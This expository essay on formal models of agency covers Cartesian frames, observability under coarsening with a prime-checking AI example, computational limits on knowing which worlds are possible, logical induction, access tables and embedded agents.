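One can divide each proposition further without changing the desirabilities. If a proposition has desirability *a* for Alice and *b* for Bob, its desirability for the group is 2(*a* + *b*)/(4 + *a* − *b*). This rises with both *a* and *b*, so the group always respects preferences that Alice and Bob share. Yet the group considers proposition 4 three times as likely as proposition 2, while Alice and Bob both consider them equally likely.

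An algebra without atoms also makes it harder to separate what people want from what they believe. Two people may disagree about whether to swim only because one of them thinks a cramp is more likely. They could compare their preferences about swimming and getting a cramp, but these depend on how likely each thinks drowning is, and the same problem arises for every more specific proposition. Broome suggests that complete possible worlds might be outcomes whose value doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but an atomless algebra has no propositions that describe them.

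## Which parts of the space an agent can observe, bring about or compute

An agent can "select" a set of worlds in several different ways. For example, nobody sues the firm in two of the worlds in the modeller's table. The owner might become convinced that the actual world is one of these two, which restricts his beliefs to that set. He might settle with the plaintiff, which puts the actual world in the set. Or he might have only a description of the set, such as "the worlds where the contract gives nobody grounds to sue", and have to work out which worlds fit it.

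He can do any of these without the others. His belief may be false, and the plaintiff may have accepted his offer without his knowing it yet. He may also know exactly which worlds a set contains without believing that the actual world is one of them or being able to make it one. Two agents who share an outcome space can differ in each of these respects.

### Events an agent can ensure

A Cartesian frame, the table of options against environment states that described the choice of a snack, represents what an agent could do. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives the example of an agent that may or may not take an umbrella:

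| Option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it's sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

An agent that has to decide before seeing the weather has only the top two rows.

An event is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside it, which means the agent has an option that brings it about whatever the environment does. It is preventable if some row lies entirely outside it, and controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable. With the top two rows, the agent can ensure seven of the sixteen events, which are the two rows themselves and every larger event that contains one of them. It can control only two events, "umbrella" and "no umbrella". With all four rows, it can ensure nine events and control four. The two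 new controllable events are that the umbrella matches the weather and that it doesn't. The agent can't ensure "rain" in either case.

We can treat taking and leaving the umbrella as the agent's basic options, and the other two rows as policies built from them. We can also treat matching and mismatching the weather as the basic options, which makes "take it" the complicated policy of matching the weather if it rains and mismatching it if it's sunny. The framework doesn't favour either description, because it defines control by the worlds that result and not by the agent's movements.

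These definitions require a guarantee, so an agent that has a 99% chance of staying dry, whatever it does, can neither ensure nor prevent staying dry. The table has no probabilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding them to future work.

Adding a remote possibility can therefore remove all of an agent's control. Suppose we add a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. In that column, all four rows lead to the same world, "meteor". The agent can't prevent any event that contains this world or ensure any event that doesn't, so it no longer controls anything. It can still ensure that either it has an umbrella or a meteor strikes.

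### Events an agent can observe

In the framework, an agent can observe an event if it can follow one option when the event occurs and another when it doesn't. More exactly, an event *S* is observable if, for any two options *a* and *b*, the agent has an option *c* that leads to the same world as *a* in every environment state where *c* leads to a world in *S*, and to the same world as *b* in every other state.

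Rain is observable if the agent has all four rows. For example, to follow "take it" in the rain and "leave it" in the sun, the agent can choose "take it only if it rains". With only the top two rows, the agent has no such option, so rain isn't observable. If an agent can observe two events, it can also observe their negations, whether both occur and whether at least one occurs.

No event is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one state. Suppose that *S* is observable, and that in some column option *a* leads to a world in *S* while option *b* leads to a world outside it. The agent must then have an option *c* that copies *b* inside *S* and *a* outside *S*. If *c* leads to a world in *S* in that column, it must be *b*'s world, which is outside *S*. If *c* leads to a world outside *S*, it must be *a*'s world, which is in *S*. Both cases are contradictory, so each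 column lies entirely inside or entirely outside an observable event. The agent's choice therefore doesn't affect whether an observable event occurs, but in every column it affects whether a controllable event occurs. In the umbrella example, observing "umbrella" would require the agent to be able to take an umbrella exactly when it isn't taking one.

The definition has some odd consequences. A bystander with only one option can observe every event, because it has no other option to switch to. With a second option, it might no longer be able to observe some of these events. An agent that faces only one environment state and can choose any of the four worlds can observe only events that are certain or impossible. In the table with the meteor, the agent counts as observing the meteor that prevents its birth, because no choice would have made a difference in that column.

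*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* accepts that this is counterintuitive, and explains that "observable" here means what the agent can condition its choices on. The partitions in earlier sections instead represent what an agent knows. Someone looking out of a window knows that it is raining and someone asleep doesn't, but if neither has a choice to make, both have a table with one row and both "observe" the rain. The definition therefore captures how an agent could use an event when it acts, not how it restricts its beliefs to that event.

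### Committing and assuming

An agent's table can shrink because it loses rows or because it loses columns. Garrabrant and colleagues call dropping options "committing" and dropping environment states "assuming". Their example is a driver whose route may have a view, depending on the weather. The worlds are numbers that represent how much she likes the result:

| Route | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
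| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The driver can ensure a result of at least 6 by taking the country road. If she commits to avoiding it, we delete the bottom row, and she can then ensure only a result of at least 5. Committing can never let her ensure a new event, because every remaining row was already there.

If she assumes that it won't rain, we delete the left column. Every remaining number is at least 5, so a result of at least 5 now seems inevitable. The seaside route also looks at least as good as the highway in both remaining columns. But her assumption doesn't affect the weather. If she takes the seaside route and it rains, she gets 1, in a world that her table no longer contains.

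Assuming that some possibilities won't occur never makes an event less ensurable, so an agent can appear more powerful just by ignoring difficulties. If an agent assumes there will be no meteor, it regains control of its umbrella in the model, but its actual risk from meteors is unchanged. The driver may delete the "rain" column because she has read a reliable forecast, or because she is ignoring the possibility of rain. The resulting table is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether she had evidence.

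Committing differs from assuming only if the driver gives up the option. If she resolves to avoid the country road but could still turn onto it, deleting its row amounts to assuming that she won't. She can make the actual world fall in a set only by taking an option whose whole row lies in that set.

A commitment can reduce or increase what an agent can observe. Someone with all four umbrella options who gives up the two that depend on the weather can no longer observe rain. If they instead give up every option but one, they can observe everything, in the same vacuous sense as the bystander.

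### Control by teams and over time

Many Cartesian frames can share the same set of worlds. For example, suppose a lamp is on exactly when Alice's switch and Bob's switch are in the same position. There are four worlds, one for each combination of positions. Alice's table has a row for each position of her switch and a column for each position of Bob's. Bob's table swaps the rows and columns. Neither Alice nor Bob can ensure that the lamp is on or that it is off. But if we treat them as a single agent, it has four options and faces no uncertainty, so it controls the lamp.

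We get Alice's table from the team's by moving Bob's choice from the rows to the columns, which Garrabrant and colleagues call "externalizing" the choice. If Alice can see Bob's switch before she sets her own, she also has the options of matching it and mismatching it, so she controls the lamp without his cooperation. Which events an agent can bring about therefore depends on who counts as the agent and who moves first, even when all the agents have the same outcome space.

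Externalizing also gives a way to represent time. In an example from *Category-theory-first approaches*, a page from the end of Garrabrant's series, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. At the start, Yosef has eight options, from two choices for the first digit and four rules for the third: always 0, always 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it. He controls the first digit. He can't observe the second, because Zoe may copy his first digit, which would make hers depend on his choice.

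Once Yosef has chosen the first digit, we can externalize that choice. The new table has four columns, one for each combination of the first two digits, and sixteen rows, one for each rule for choosing the third digit from those two. Yosef can now observe the second digit but no longer controls the first. The page proves that as more of an agent's choices move into the past, the set of events it controls can only shrink, and the set it can observe can only grow.

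We could say that Yosef has since eliminated the worlds that begin with the other digit. Garrabrant prefers to keep all eight worlds in the outcome space and say that Yosef can now tell apart worlds that he couldn't condition on before. On this view, the passage of time refines a partition of the worlds rather than selecting a subset of them.

### The prime number and the heat

Suppose a coarsening maps the worlds of a detailed table to those of a simpler one, and an event can be expressed in both. According to *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, the agent can then ensure the event in both tables or in neither, and the same is true of controlling it. A row that lies inside the event stays inside it when we delete details that don't affect whether the event occurs.

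Observability carries over only from the detailed table to the simpler one. The page shows this with an AI system that receives a number and has to answer whether it is prime. If the system computes the answer, it uses a lot of energy and gets hot. It can also answer without computing anything, or waste energy for no reason before it answers:

| Strategy | Number is prime | Number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
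| Compute, then answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Compute, then answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Say "prime" without computing | right, cold | wrong, cold |
| Say "not prime" without computing | wrong, cold | right, cold |
| Waste energy and say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy and say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

(Each world also records whether the number is prime, so the table contains eight different worlds.)

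If we ignore the heat, the system can observe whether the number is prime. Only four different rows remain: always right, always wrong, always "prime" and always "not prime". For any two of these rows, one of the four matches the first when the number is prime and the second when it isn't. For example, the always right row matches always "prime" for primes and always "not prime" for other numbers, and the system can produce it by computing the answer and reporting it correctly.

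If we include the heat from computing, primality is no longer observable. Suppose the system has to copy "say 'prime' without computing" when the number is prime, and "say 'not prime' without computing" when it isn't. This would require a row that gives the right answer in both columns without producing heat, and there is no such row. The system can compute the right answer, but the heat makes the resulting world different from the worlds of the strategies it was supposed to copy.

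Both tables describe the same system. Someone who reads only its answers would say it can observe primality, while an engineer who also monitors its temperature would say, using the same definition, that it can't. They agree about every fact they both record. So what an agent can observe under this definition depends on the level of description as well as on the agent and the number.

Adding detail can't make an event observable if it wasn't observable in the coarser description. A real agent that looks at something usually differs physically from one that doesn't, so an agent described in enough detail may be able to observe very little. Observability also depends on which options the agent has. If the system commits to running hot, we delete the two cold rows, and the remaining four again include one for every combination it needs. Primality is then observable even though the description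 still includes the heat.

This could be a reason to define observation differently. Ay and Löhr's Umwelt depends on what reaches an agent's sensors, so recording the system's temperature wouldn't change it unless the system could sense heat. But a definition based on sensors takes the boundary between agent and environment as given, and Garrabrant wants to derive inputs and outputs from the agent's choices. In a discussion on *Category-theory-first approaches*, he wonders whether ignoring details and learning over time make events observable in the same way. A reply suggests they don't, because externalizing a choice leaves the same worlds in the table, while deleting the heat merges some of them.

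### Telling which worlds are possible

The prime-number table treats computing as one more option, which uses energy, but it doesn't explain how there can be two columns. Either column could occur if somebody were going to pick the number at random. For one particular number, though, arithmetic leaves only one column possible, and the system has to do the calculation to find out which. If the number is 1,001, for example, "the number is prime" is contradictory, because 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13. *Category-theory-first approaches* calls connecting Cartesian frames with this kind of uncertainty "a major open problem", because the framework assumes a set of worlds that are all genuinely possible.

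The same difficulty arises outside arithmetic. Suppose each world is a list of bits, and we describe a set of worlds by constraints on those bits. Anyone can quickly check whether a given world meets all the constraints, but finding out whether any world does can be much harder. To find that three bits can't all differ from one another, we only had to go through eight worlds. With 300 bits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ worlds, far too many to go through.

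A faster method exists if each constraint involves only two bits. If constraints can involve three, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that problems of this kind are as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Computer scientists call the hardest such problems NP-complete, and most believe that no fast general method for them exists. (Garrabrant asks, as a minor open question, whether it is NP-complete to decide if a structure-preserving map exists between two Cartesian frames. In a 2020 talk on the framework, he interprets such a map as showing that one agent is at least as strong as another.)

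More expressive languages make the problem worse. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is consistent. If a sentence is contradictory, a systematic search through all proofs will eventually find the contradiction. If it is consistent, the search never ends and never establishes that there is no contradiction.

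An agent can refer to a set of worlds that it can't list. For example, "the worlds that meet these constraints" is a definite set, and an agent may decide to act as though the actual world were in it, even if the agent can't name a single member or tell whether the set is empty. Two agents with the same definition of their outcome space may have worked out different amounts of it, so one may still treat as possible a world that the other has found to be contradictory.

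### Prices for unproved claims

An agent has to act before it has settled all such questions, so it needs probabilities for claims it has neither proved nor refuted. The usual rules of probability don't help much, because they require every logical truth to have probability 1 from the start. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed a different standard, which they called logical induction.

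Their method treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.7. Each day, a slow but reliable theorem-prover adds to a list of proved claims, and the market sets new prices. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs that buy and sell shares at those prices.

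Suppose the market prices both "this digit of pi is odd" and "this digit of pi is not odd" at 0.6, and does the same for one digit after another. A trader can sell a share in each claim for a total of 1.2. It must pay out exactly 1, so it makes 0.2 every time without knowing any of the digits. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. The prices satisfy the standard if no such trader exists.

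Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. Roughly, it simulates a growing collection of traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. The resulting prices have several useful properties:

- The price of each claim settles down in the long run, and the final prices are consistent with one another as probabilities.
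- If a fast program can generate an endless series of provable claims, the market learns to price new claims in the series near 1, often long before the theorem-prover reaches them.
- If no sufficiently fast method can predict a series of distant digits of pi better than a coin toss, the prices for "odd" approach ½.

These guarantees are about the long run and don't cover how good the price of a particular claim is on a particular day. The algorithm is also much too slow to use in practice. It matters because it shows that an agent can have reasonable probabilities before it knows which worlds are consistent.

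Whether a trader counts as exploiting the market depends on the value of its shares in every world that the proofs found so far haven't ruled out. A world here assigns "true" or "false" to every claim in the language. This set of worlds shrinks as the theorem-prover proves more, but on any given day it may still contain worlds with hidden contradictions, and the agent can't identify them all. The agent never finishes removing these worlds, so it never completely selects the possible ones. Instead, its prices gradually approach a probability distribution over consistent worlds only.

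### Information for one task but not another

Logical induction gives each claim a single price on each day, but people can often use information in one situation but not in another. Most people can confirm at once that "dreamt" is an English word ending in "mt", yet many of them couldn't name an English word with that ending if asked. It is hard to describe their beliefs with one set of worlds. If "dreamt" ends in "mt" in every world in the set, it is hard to see why they can't name the word. If it doesn't in some of those worlds, it is hard to see how they can confirm its ending.

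The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that to predict or explain what people do, we can't just list the information they have. We have to specify which information is available to them for which purposes. They do this with an access table, which pairs each task with the information that the person can use for it. For somebody who is good at multiplying but bad at finding factors, part of the table might look like this:

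| Task | Available information |
|---|---|
| Say whether 7 × 11 × 13 is 1,001 | It is |
| Find three factors of 1,001 | None that helps |

A hint can move the person from the bottom task to the top one without giving them any new fact about numbers. Elga and Rayo also apply the approach to imperfect memory, confusion and the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something.

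In later work they turn this into a theory of decisions. They model a state of mind as a separate probability function for each condition under which the person might have to choose. When the person's attention shifts, logical facts that are obvious from the new focus become available. On this account, thinking is a series of choices about what to attend to next, and a person can be rational without already knowing every consequence of what they believe.

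The theory can fit any behaviour, however foolish, if its access table has a new row for every situation. The table is informative only if it groups many situations into a few tasks, or if general principles, such as the one about obvious facts, connect its rows.

On this account, an agent may restrict its beliefs to different sets of worlds for different purposes, which makes two agents harder to compare. If Alice can recognise the factors of 1,001 but not find them, and Bob can do both, their models agree on recognising the factors but not on finding them. There may be no single subset of worlds that represents what either of them believes.

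### An agent that is part of the world

The limits so far would also apply to an agent outside the world it models. Emmy, the imaginary agent who lives inside her environment, has further limits, some of which follow from counting. Suppose 30 bits describe her whole world, ten of them are her memory, and every combination of bits is possible. Then there are more than a billion possible worlds, but her memory has only 1,024 states, so each state is compatible with 2²⁰ worlds, or 1,048,576.

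Emmy can believe that one particular world is actual, but she would form the same belief in all of the million or so worlds where her memory is in the same state, and it would be true in only one of them. To be right in every one of these worlds, her beliefs must leave all of them possible. She can rule out the worlds where her memory is in a different state, but she can't determine the remaining 20 bits.

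The counting depends on every combination being possible. If the laws of Emmy's world allowed only 1,024 worlds, each with a different state of her memory, her memory state would identify the world exactly. A large world may also have a short description, such as a few laws and a simple starting point, and a program can contain a complete description of its own code. Emmy might then have an accurate theory of everything, including herself, and still not know what will happen next, because working it out could take her longer than waiting for it to happen.

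Her own choices are a different obstacle, which more memory or speed wouldn't remove. Suppose a machine tells Emmy whether she will take her umbrella, and she is free to respond however she likes. If she does the opposite of whatever it predicts, no prediction it gives her can be correct. This is an instance of the earlier result about Cartesian frames. Emmy controls whether she takes the umbrella, so she can't also observe it in the sense of basing that same choice on it. Turing used a similar argument to show that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

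*Category-theory-first approaches* discusses a puzzle in which an agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action, and then has to choose. Its choice helps determine whether such a proof exists. Garrabrant suspects that some details of the proof are therefore not true inputs to the decision. He would like to say that deciding how to respond to a proof comes before the proof itself in a kind of "logical time", even if the agent reads the proof first. He hopes Cartesian frames will help make this idea precise, but they don't yet.

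Emmy can still think about the worlds in which she takes the umbrella, and can make one of them actual by taking it. She can also predict that she will take it, if she has made up her mind. Once she has really given up every option that leaves the umbrella behind, "Emmy takes the umbrella" is true in every remaining cell of the table. The event is then both ensurable and observable, but only because she no longer has a choice.
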